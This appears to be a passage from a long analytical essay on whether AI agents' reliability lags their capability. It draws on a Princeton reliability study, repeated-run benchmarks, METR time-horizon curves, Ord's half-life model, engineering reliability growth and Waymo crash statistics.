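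Safety improved the most. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Haiku broke at least one rule, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity, in 64% of the airline tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation across all the models. GPT-5.5's violations were, on average, nearly as serious as Haiku's. GPT-4o made all of these judgments, so the figures depend on how well an older model recognizes violations.

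### How far the overall score lags

On the Princeton tracker, average accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 17% for Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, to 80% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest. Their overall reliability scores are 0.69 and 0.85, and the highest reliability score for any model is 0.87. On a chart, accuracy climbs steeply while reliability looks almost flat.

That picture exaggerates the lag, because a score that starts at 0.69 can't rise by 63 points. A fairer comparison is how much each measure's shortfall from a perfect score shrank. Between Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the failure rate fell from 83% to 20%, a factor of about 4, while unreliability (1 minus the reliability score) fell from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of about 2. Measured in nines, reliability improved about half as much as accuracy.

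Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new, so comparisons between similar models are more informative. The next table shows averages across the two benchmarks.

| Older and newer model | Failure rate | Change | Unreliability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 53% to 29% | −46% | 0.24 to 0.16 | −33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 38% to 21% | −45% | 0.20 to 0.16 | −20% |
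| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 47% to 20% | −58% | 0.27 to 0.15 | −44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 25% to 21% | −17% | 0.13 to 0.14 | +8% |

Reliability lagged behind capability in every pair, but in two pairs unreliability fell by at least a third in about a year or less. The small increase for Claude is within rounding error.

Princeton says that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. For GPT-5.5, the predecessor must be GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on, which the study tested as a separate model, because GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 0.79, compared with 0.72 for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Most of that difference came from better handling of tool faults, while consistency rose only from 0.59 to 0.61.

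The overall score also partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, because it loses 1 point for each failure and nothing for each success. Early models came close to doing this, so some of the later models' gains in predictability reflect higher accuracy. Predictability accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement in the overall score from Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Removing the effect of accuracy completely would probably make the lag look larger.

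An outside review on PREreview questioned the preprint's use of equal weights in the overall score. A bank might care far more about wrong payments than about an agent's running costs, while a research team might have the opposite priorities. The reviewer also asked whether some metrics measure the same property, and noted that a model's stated confidence can depend on how one asks for it.

Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons they could be wrong. First, their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they chose the list before running the experiments so that the results could not influence it. Second, high enough accuracy might make reliability unimportant, since users might tolerate a 1% failure rate even if the failures were completely unpredictable. The researchers doubt this for unsupervised, high-stakes work. Third, reliability could be improving quickly in absolute terms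 while still trailing accuracy, and the table gives this some support.

### What a user would notice

When an agent has just completed a task and its owner wants to give it the same task, the owner cares about the chance that it will succeed again, not how consistently it fails at other tasks. We can calculate that chance from the study's accuracy and outcome consistency.

With five runs per task, the chance that two different runs of the same task disagree is 0.625 × (1 − outcome consistency). A task with four successes shows why: four of its ten possible pairs of runs contain the one failure, and 0.625 × (1 − 0.36) is also 0.4. In half of these disagreements the success comes first. Dividing by accuracy then gives the share of successes that would turn into failures on a second attempt:

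share of successes that fail on repetition = 0.3125 × (1 − outcome consistency) ÷ accuracy

For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, this is 0.3125 × 0.40 ÷ 0.628, or 20%.

| GAIA | Failure rate | Successes that fail on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 67% to 37% | 40% to 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 48% to 24% | 16% to 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 53% to 21% | 18% to 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 32% to 27% | 7% to 7% |

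In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the share of successes that don't repeat fell at least as fast as the failure rate. GPT-5.5 had almost the same outcome consistency as GPT-5.2, but after succeeding at a task, it was half as likely to fail when it repeated the task. Both models gave mixed results on a similar number of tasks, but GPT-5.5 completed many more tasks every time, so a user could reasonably call it the more reliable agent.

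Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable model is sure to be reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect, and that until then two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. That is right, but a metric that removes the effect of accuracy can't show whether a user's experience is improving, because higher accuracy is one of the main ways it improves. The study gives good evidence that the nature of failures has changed slowly, but weaker evidence that users face a growing reliability problem.

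The case for a lag looks strongest for discrimination, which got worse on GAIA even as accuracy rose.

### Other tests with repeated runs

τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024, and other researchers have since reported it for many more agents. In a typical example from early 2026, *LOGIGEN*, which presents a method for generating training tasks, reports results for a 32-billion-parameter model on retail tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model succeeded on 81.6% of single attempts but completed only 56.1% of tasks four times out of four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been 44%. The failures were therefore partly concentrated in certain tasks, but not enough for the agent to be dependable on the rest.

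*One Success Isn't Reliability* gives the clearest evidence against the idea that reliability generally lags behind capability. This benchmark tests 18 models on business workflows, such as updating insurance claims and giving employees access to software, with 20 runs per task. It includes newer models than the Princeton study. A run passes only if the final records are exactly right, with no missing or extra changes.

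| | Average success rate | Tasks completed in all 20 runs | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose by 12 points, and the share of tasks completed every time rose by 35 points. Reliability improved much faster than accuracy, the opposite of what the Princeton study found. GPT-6 Astra still fails often, but it mostly fails the same tasks each time, so users can learn which tasks to give it.

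The same table supports the Princeton group's view that accuracy and reliability are separate properties. Kimi-K3 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra but succeeded every time on far fewer tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 11% all 20 times. A company that compared these models by average success rate would badly misjudge how they differ. Error messages wouldn't reliably catch the failures either, because many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records.

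Variation between runs is still common in 2026 models. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, 12 models attempted 73 tasks three times each. In 31% of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash both had success rates of 59%, but Qwen3.7-Max completed 51% of the tasks all three times, compared with 43% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

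*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that scores on the median task hardly changed between runs, but scores on a minority of tasks varied widely. Of 24 tasks passed at least once, only 12 were passed every time. Among the models tested on the same 50 tasks, the share of tasks with unstable results ranged from 18% to 46%. The average score barely moved because tasks that improved on a second run offset those that got worse, so a stable average doesn't show that individual results are stable.

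Measuring instability also takes many runs. The same study tested Claude Sonnet twice under one configuration, first on 87 tasks and then on 50 of those tasks. Results were unstable on 25% of the tasks in one test and 46% in the other, a bigger gap than expected from the choice of tasks alone. For coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain in average success on a 500-task benchmark takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. The Princeton scores rest on five runs and far fewer tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

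An agent can also be consistently wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents doing multi-stage analysis proceed, change course or stop when they should. On the tasks that called for a change of course, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The best agent did so on 11% of these tasks. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so retrying would not have helped much.

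In the cockpit tests, by contrast, many failures looked like slips, where the agent missed a step it was able to perform. When an agent skipped a required step in a failed run, the researchers checked whether it had performed that step in either of its other two runs of the same task. For 10 of the 12 models, it had done so in more than half of these cases.

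## How success falls as tasks get longer

Repeated runs measure how dependable an agent is at tasks of a fixed length, but most claims about automation concern much longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Its results include some of the best evidence against a general reliability lag. Up to early 2025, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew as fast as the length they completed half the time. But 80% is still below 90%, or "one nine" of reliability. Estimates of the task length a single model can complete 99% of the time can range from about 20 seconds to ten minutes, depending on which curve the analyst fits.

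### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

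A task's length is the time a person would need to do it, which is a measure of difficulty and not of how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The lengths assume a person who is new to the material, so a two-hour task would take a freelancer two hours, but someone who already knew the code might need much less. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could do them in parallel.

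METR then fits a curve for each agent, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Rearranging this gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

With β = 1, doubling a task's length doubles the odds of failure, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/99 of it. METR's original curves were slightly flatter. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope at which each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

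A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same result. That figure would be about 60% if each run succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve.

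Time horizons therefore reflect both what an agent can do and how consistently it does it. One way to separate the two is to require several successes in a row. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally risky and every run were independent, METR's average slope would make it about seven times shorter. Requiring repeated success therefore shortens the horizon much less than simple pass^k arithmetic implies.

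### Whether the 80% horizon is keeping up

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was roughly five times shorter but followed a similar trend. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the doubling times as 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. The margin of error on the first figure is about 40 days, so these estimates rule out a large lag but not a small one.

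On these figures, AI reached 80% success at a given task length a little over a year after it reached 50%, and that gap was not growing. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability in general improves more slowly than capability. It doesn't directly contradict the Princeton finding, though, because an agent can extend its 80% horizon just by learning to do tasks it used to fail every time.

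Later measurements are less reassuring. The next table combines Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures for o3 and GPT-5 collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |
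| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

In about a year, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. The first three rows come from METR's original task suite and an older fitting method that tended to make 80% horizons too short. Correcting for this would probably show the gap between the two horizons widening more.

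In March 2026 METR published a sensitivity analysis by Alexander Barry that gives a reason for caution about the last row. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, but if METR's curve is steep enough to fit the harder tasks, it predicts almost certain success on the easy ones. If it predicts 99.9% success and the agent achieves 90%, the mismatch counts heavily against the fit, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. This shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon.

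Barry tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from 10 to a little over 4, about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier.

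So the apparent lag in Opus 4.6 depends on a few failures on short tasks. These failures matter, because unexpected failures on easy work are what users mean by unreliability. But they are weak evidence about how often the model completes a two-hour task, which is what an 80% horizon is supposed to measure.

Barry also tried giving every model the same slope, which fixes the ratio between the two horizons. This version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than any other he tested. It gives Opus 4.6 horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about 5. METR's data therefore don't give good reason to think that the ratio differs between models. But with so few tasks, a moderate lag could easily go undetected.

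Errors in the human times make the 80% horizon look too short as well. Barry estimates that 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. If a task takes humans much longer than estimated, an agent may fail at it and appear unreliable on short tasks. Correcting for these errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20% and lower the longest 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry considers both figures very uncertain.

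Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons in the first three rows are all inside this range, while the 50% horizons are all above it. The 80% horizon may therefore have been easier to lengthen in 2024 and 2025, which would make its growth weaker evidence that reliability improved.

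### Ord's half-life model

Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, however far it has already got. This constant hazard rate, which also describes radioactive decay, gives each agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

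The hazard would be constant if long tasks consisted of many steps that all had to go right, and the agent rarely recovered from a mistake. A tenfold longer horizon would then require a tenfold lower error rate per step, which is one more nine of reliability. If this model is right, the exponential growth of time horizons means that agents have been gaining nines at a steady pace, one every 23 months if horizons double every 7 months. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which connects horizons to error rates in the same way, adds that error rates typically fall as a power law in computing power. Each nine may therefore take the same amount of time only because developers keep increasing the computing power they use.

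The half-life model also implies how long users must wait for high reliability. Once the 50% horizon reaches a given length, the other horizons would reach it after the delays shown in the table. The last column uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, METR's estimate for recent models after it enlarged its task suite in January 2026.

| Success rate | Horizon relative to the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4.3 months |
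|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Each further nine | a further 1/10 | 1.9 years more | 1.2 years more |

Ord rounds the delays in the third column to 1, 2, 4 and 6 years. In this model, reliability and capability improve at the same rate, but an employer who needs 99.9% success on day-long tasks must still wait years after agents first complete half of them. A fixed delay like this would hold back automation even though the gap never widened. The delay would be shorter if horizons grew faster.

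In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the risk of failure changes over time:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k, the shape, sets how the hazard changes during the task. With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for METR's human professionals. With k = 0.6, the hazard ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour, and with k = 0.37 it is 23%.

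The shape parameter barely changed as models improved. Almost all the progress came from the other parameter, which stretches the curve to longer times without changing its form. This supports the view that horizons at all success rates grow together. But a shape of 0.6 also means a longer delay, because it puts the 99% horizon ten doublings behind the 50% horizon instead of six. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, that delay is 3.6 years, the same as Ord's first model gives with a doubling time of 7 months.

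### Estimates of the 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters little at 50% success, where all the curves fit the same data, but a great deal at the success rates that unsupervised work would need. The table below applies four curves to an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. "Log-logistic" is the statistical name for METR's curve.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
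|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 3 hours | 1.3 hours | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Log-logistic, slope fitted to Opus 4.6 | 1.2 hours | 18 minutes | 19 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

For example, the 99% horizon of the Weibull curve is 12 hours times (−ln(0.99) / ln 2)^(1/0.6). The ratio in parentheses is 0.0145, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.00086, so the horizon is about 37 seconds.

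The data don't settle which curve is right. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord leans toward the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. According to Ord, the 99% horizons from the two fits differ by a factor of about 20. The last row shows that the slope matters as much as the type of curve. Those few failures on easy tasks flattened the slope, so a handful of odd results on short tasks can change the estimated 99% horizon by an order of magnitude.

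METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike. This is reasonable, but it extrapolates from failure rates of 50% and 20% to one of 1%, where different kinds of failure may dominate.

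An agent may not have a 99.9% horizon. One of Barry's alternative curves assumes that an agent fails at least 0.5% of the time, however short or easy the task. In that case, reaching 99.9% reliability would require finding and removing the causes of these baseline failures, and a longer 50% horizon would not be evidence that anyone had done so.

### Whether the risk really falls during a task

Zhao shows that METR's curves can't support the conclusion Hamilton's result seems to imply, that an agent that gets through the first hour of a task is likely to finish it. This is because each point on the curves comes from different tasks.

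Suppose an agent's success rate halves with every hour of task length on half of all tasks, and with every ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate is then 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard that gave 72% after one hour would give only 4% after ten. Each task's hazard is constant, but the hazard appears to fall because almost all the longer tasks that the agent completes are from the easier group. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but differing hazards, a Weibull fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's values for AI agents.

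Ord had raised this possibility in his first essay, and Zhao's proof suggests that he gave up the half-life model too quickly, at least for individual tasks. But Ord is still right that anyone predicting an agent's success rate on an unfamiliar short task should use the flatter curve, because the task might be one of the hard ones.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used this method on METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls during a task. For 9 of the 10 most capable models in the newer data, the results suggested that it rises. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten showed a clear rise. Zhao also had to assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length as that part.

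Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. The open model Qwen3-8B got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, doubling a 48-step task to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 32 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao repeated the Qwen3-8B test with the model's recommended settings, most of the extra failures came after step 18. These are small models and an artificial task, but the experiment shows that a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task.

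This is a problem for any calculation that raises a fixed per-step success rate to the power of the number of steps. A developer who measures the error rate on short tasks may be too optimistic about long ones. Splitting a long task might help, because Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to its short-task level when Zhao gave it the second 24 steps as a separate task. But the model needed the correct intermediate result to start from, and in practice something would have to check that result.

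### Human failures on the same tasks

METR's human professionals also failed often. Ord estimates from METR's chart that they succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half and above 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be about 6%. Taken literally, Ord's estimates give people a 50% horizon one eighth as long as Opus 4.6's.

Few professionals fit that description in their normal work. The participants had no background in the project, and *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* notes that they had an eight-hour limit and that only those who persisted and succeeded count toward a task's length. Some failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The human curve also pools people of different ability, which flattens it as pooling easy and hard tasks does. The lower shape value for humans is therefore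 weak evidence that people recover from mistakes better than agents do, although they may.

Extrapolating the human curve also shows why the 99% estimates deserve little trust. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and Hamilton's shape of 0.37, a human professional would have a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds. People can clearly do some longer tasks with 99% reliability, so the extrapolation fails for humans, and there is no reason to trust it more for AI agents. But Barry mentions research suggesting that people fail at even trivial work 0.5% to 1% of the time.

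Leaving out failed human attempts affects the level of AI time horizons more than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend, but this has not been tested.

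### Tasks longer than 16 hours

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the best agents reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Using only METR's private tasks cut the estimate from 12 hours to about 7. METR now warns that this task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in May 2026 it stopped adding models to its time-horizon chart. METR had already concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks.

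On November 20, 2026, METR published a replacement task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the exponential trend has continued, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a model succeeds at 40-hour tasks 50% of the time, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time is about 35 minutes if its hazard (the rate of failure at each point in a task) is constant, and about 2 minutes if the hazard follows a Weibull distribution with a shape of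 0.6.

The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. A long horizon on automatically scored tasks therefore doesn't guarantee an equally long one on less clearly defined work.

Companies' own data suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons predicted from the models' scores on a general capability index. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The predicted horizons are not METR measurements, and real assignments differ from benchmark tasks in much more than length, so the comparison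 can't isolate reliability as the cause of the gap. But if the slower growth continues, the matching 50% and 80% trends on METR's tasks will be a poor guide to how soon companies can rely on agents for long assignments.

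## What engineering history says about the cost of each nine

How long employers will wait for dependable agents depends on how much work each nine takes. The best-known estimate is Karpathy's "march of nines", in which every nine takes the same amount of work. He told Patel in October 2025 that his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, with more to go. That is 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, a range that includes the 23 months Ord's half-life model implied for agents. But Karpathy's estimate was rough. He said he didn't know the exact number, and he didn't specify whether he meant failures per mile, per drive or per maneuver.

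Some engineers make the stronger claim that each nine costs more than the last. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's book on running large online services, says that one step up in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous step. The two claims lead to very different forecasts over several nines.

Karpathy has since become much more positive about coding agents. In the October interview, he expected it to take about a decade before agents could work like employees or interns. By January 2026 he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes a later talk in which Karpathy couldn't remember when he had last corrected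 one. He joined Anthropic in May, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so he now has a commercial interest in the subject, but he made the January and February remarks before then.

These remarks are compatible with the march of nines. An agent that improves from finishing half its tasks to finishing nine in ten has only reached one nine, but its users will notice a big difference. Programmers can also read and rerun an agent's code, so they may find the agent very useful long before anyone would trust it to work alone.

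### What equal and rising costs imply

If every nine takes the same effort, c, then after a total effort of E

failure rate = 10^(−E/c)

At Karpathy's pace, a team with a 90% reliable demonstration would take seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. Those four additional nines would take four times as much work as one. If each nine instead takes ten times as much work as the last, the four together would take 1,111 times as much work as the first of them (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000).

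In practice, the work needed for each extra nine could stay the same or grow. It would stay the same if a team could keep adding independent checks that each caught nine in ten of the remaining errors, because every nine would take one more check. It would grow if failures came from many separate faults, some common and most rare. Suppose the second most common fault causes a quarter as many failures as the most common one, the third a ninth as many, and so on. Fixing the 100 most common faults then leaves about a tenth as many failures as fixing the 10 most common. Each nine therefore takes ten times as many fixes as the one before, even if every fix is equally hard.

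In machine learning, error often falls as a power law in training compute. If error is proportional to 1/C^a, where C is training compute and a is a constant, cutting error tenfold requires 10^(1/a) times as much compute. The last column of this table assumes compute grows fourfold every year.

| Exponent a | Compute for one more nine | Compute for three more nines | Time per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
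| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1.7 years |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times | 3.3 years |
| 0.3 | about 2,000 times | 10 billion times | 5.5 years |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^30 times | 17 years |

Each nine here takes the same number of doublings of compute, 3.3 with an exponent of 1 and 11 with an exponent of 0.3, so each requires more additional compute than the last. Reliability can still improve at a steady pace while compute grows exponentially, but progress slows sharply if a developer's budget stops growing. With an exponent of 1 and the same spending every year, a team that has reached some level of reliability after one year needs nine more years for the next nine and another 90 for the one after that.

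Karpathy's experience doesn't show whether each nine took more resources than the last, because Tesla's resources grew so much while he was there. The company delivered about 100,000 cars in 2017 and 1.3 million in 2022, and its cars supply data for training the driving software. The resources needed for each nine could easily have risen steeply even if the time stayed at two years.

The exponent matters most in this calculation, but estimates of it for AI agents' failure rates are scarce. The best-known scaling result for language models, from a 2020 OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan, gives an exponent of about 0.05 for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If failure rates fell that slowly, another nine would be prohibitively expensive. But failures on a particular task can fall much faster than loss, as the rapid growth of time horizons suggests.

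### Reliability growth in hardware

Engineers have measured how failure rates fall as they test a machine and fix its faults. In 1964 James Duane of General Electric plotted the failure records of several kinds of equipment, including aircraft generators, against total operating hours. With both scales logarithmic, the points lay close to straight lines. In other words, the cumulative failure rate (all failures so far divided by all hours so far) followed a power law:

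cumulative failure rate = K × T^(−α)

Here T is total operating time, K depends on the machine, and α is the growth rate, which was around 0.5 in Duane's data. Later test programs often had lower values, nearer 0.3.

In the 1970s Larry Crow, a statistician working for the US Army, turned Duane's pattern into a probability model, which lets engineers put confidence intervals on their estimates. The model also separates a machine's current failure rate from its historical average. The current rate is (1 − α) times the average, where α is the growth rate, so a machine with a growth rate of 0.5 now fails half as often as it has on average.

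The formula for how much testing a nine takes is the same as the one for compute, with operating time in place of C. At a growth rate of 0.5, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 100 times as much total testing, and by the end the engineers will have seen ten times as many failures as before. At 0.3, it takes about 2,000 times as much testing. This is good evidence that each nine takes more testing than the last when engineers improve a machine by running it, waiting for it to break and fixing the cause, since failures take longer to find as they become rarer.

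However, a thousand machines can run at once, so a long total testing time need not take long on the calendar. Crow's model also describes gradual improvement within one phase of testing, whereas a redesign can cut the failure rate suddenly. A new AI model is often more like a redesign than a repair, so its developer might gain a nine without the extra testing time the old curve predicts, though a redesign can also introduce new faults.

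### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are Karpathy's main example. He dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself. Around 2014 he took what he calls a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that later became Waymo, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, about six years after his ride and more than three decades after the truck.

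Growth was much faster after that. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a human driver. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million such miles, according to Waymo's safety data, so the total had doubled about every five months on average. In the most recent quarter, growth slowed to a rate that would double the total in ten months. The service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet has 4,000 cars, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

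The next table compares Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The last column converts the reduction into nines.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Nines gained over humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Airbag deployed in the driver's own vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 1.3 |
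| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 1.3 |

Human drivers complete more than 99.999% of miles without an injury crash, so a self-driving car needs over five nines per mile just to match them. Waymo has since gone roughly one nine beyond that. The number of nines is lower when measured per trip, because a trip of several miles has more chances to go wrong than a single mile, but a tenfold drop in the crash rate adds one nine in either case.

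The figures for serious crashes depend on very few events. Waymo had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies that it had about three. With so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The trend is even less certain. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles found an 85% reduction. The figure was 92% after 170 million miles, according to Waymo, and is 95% now.

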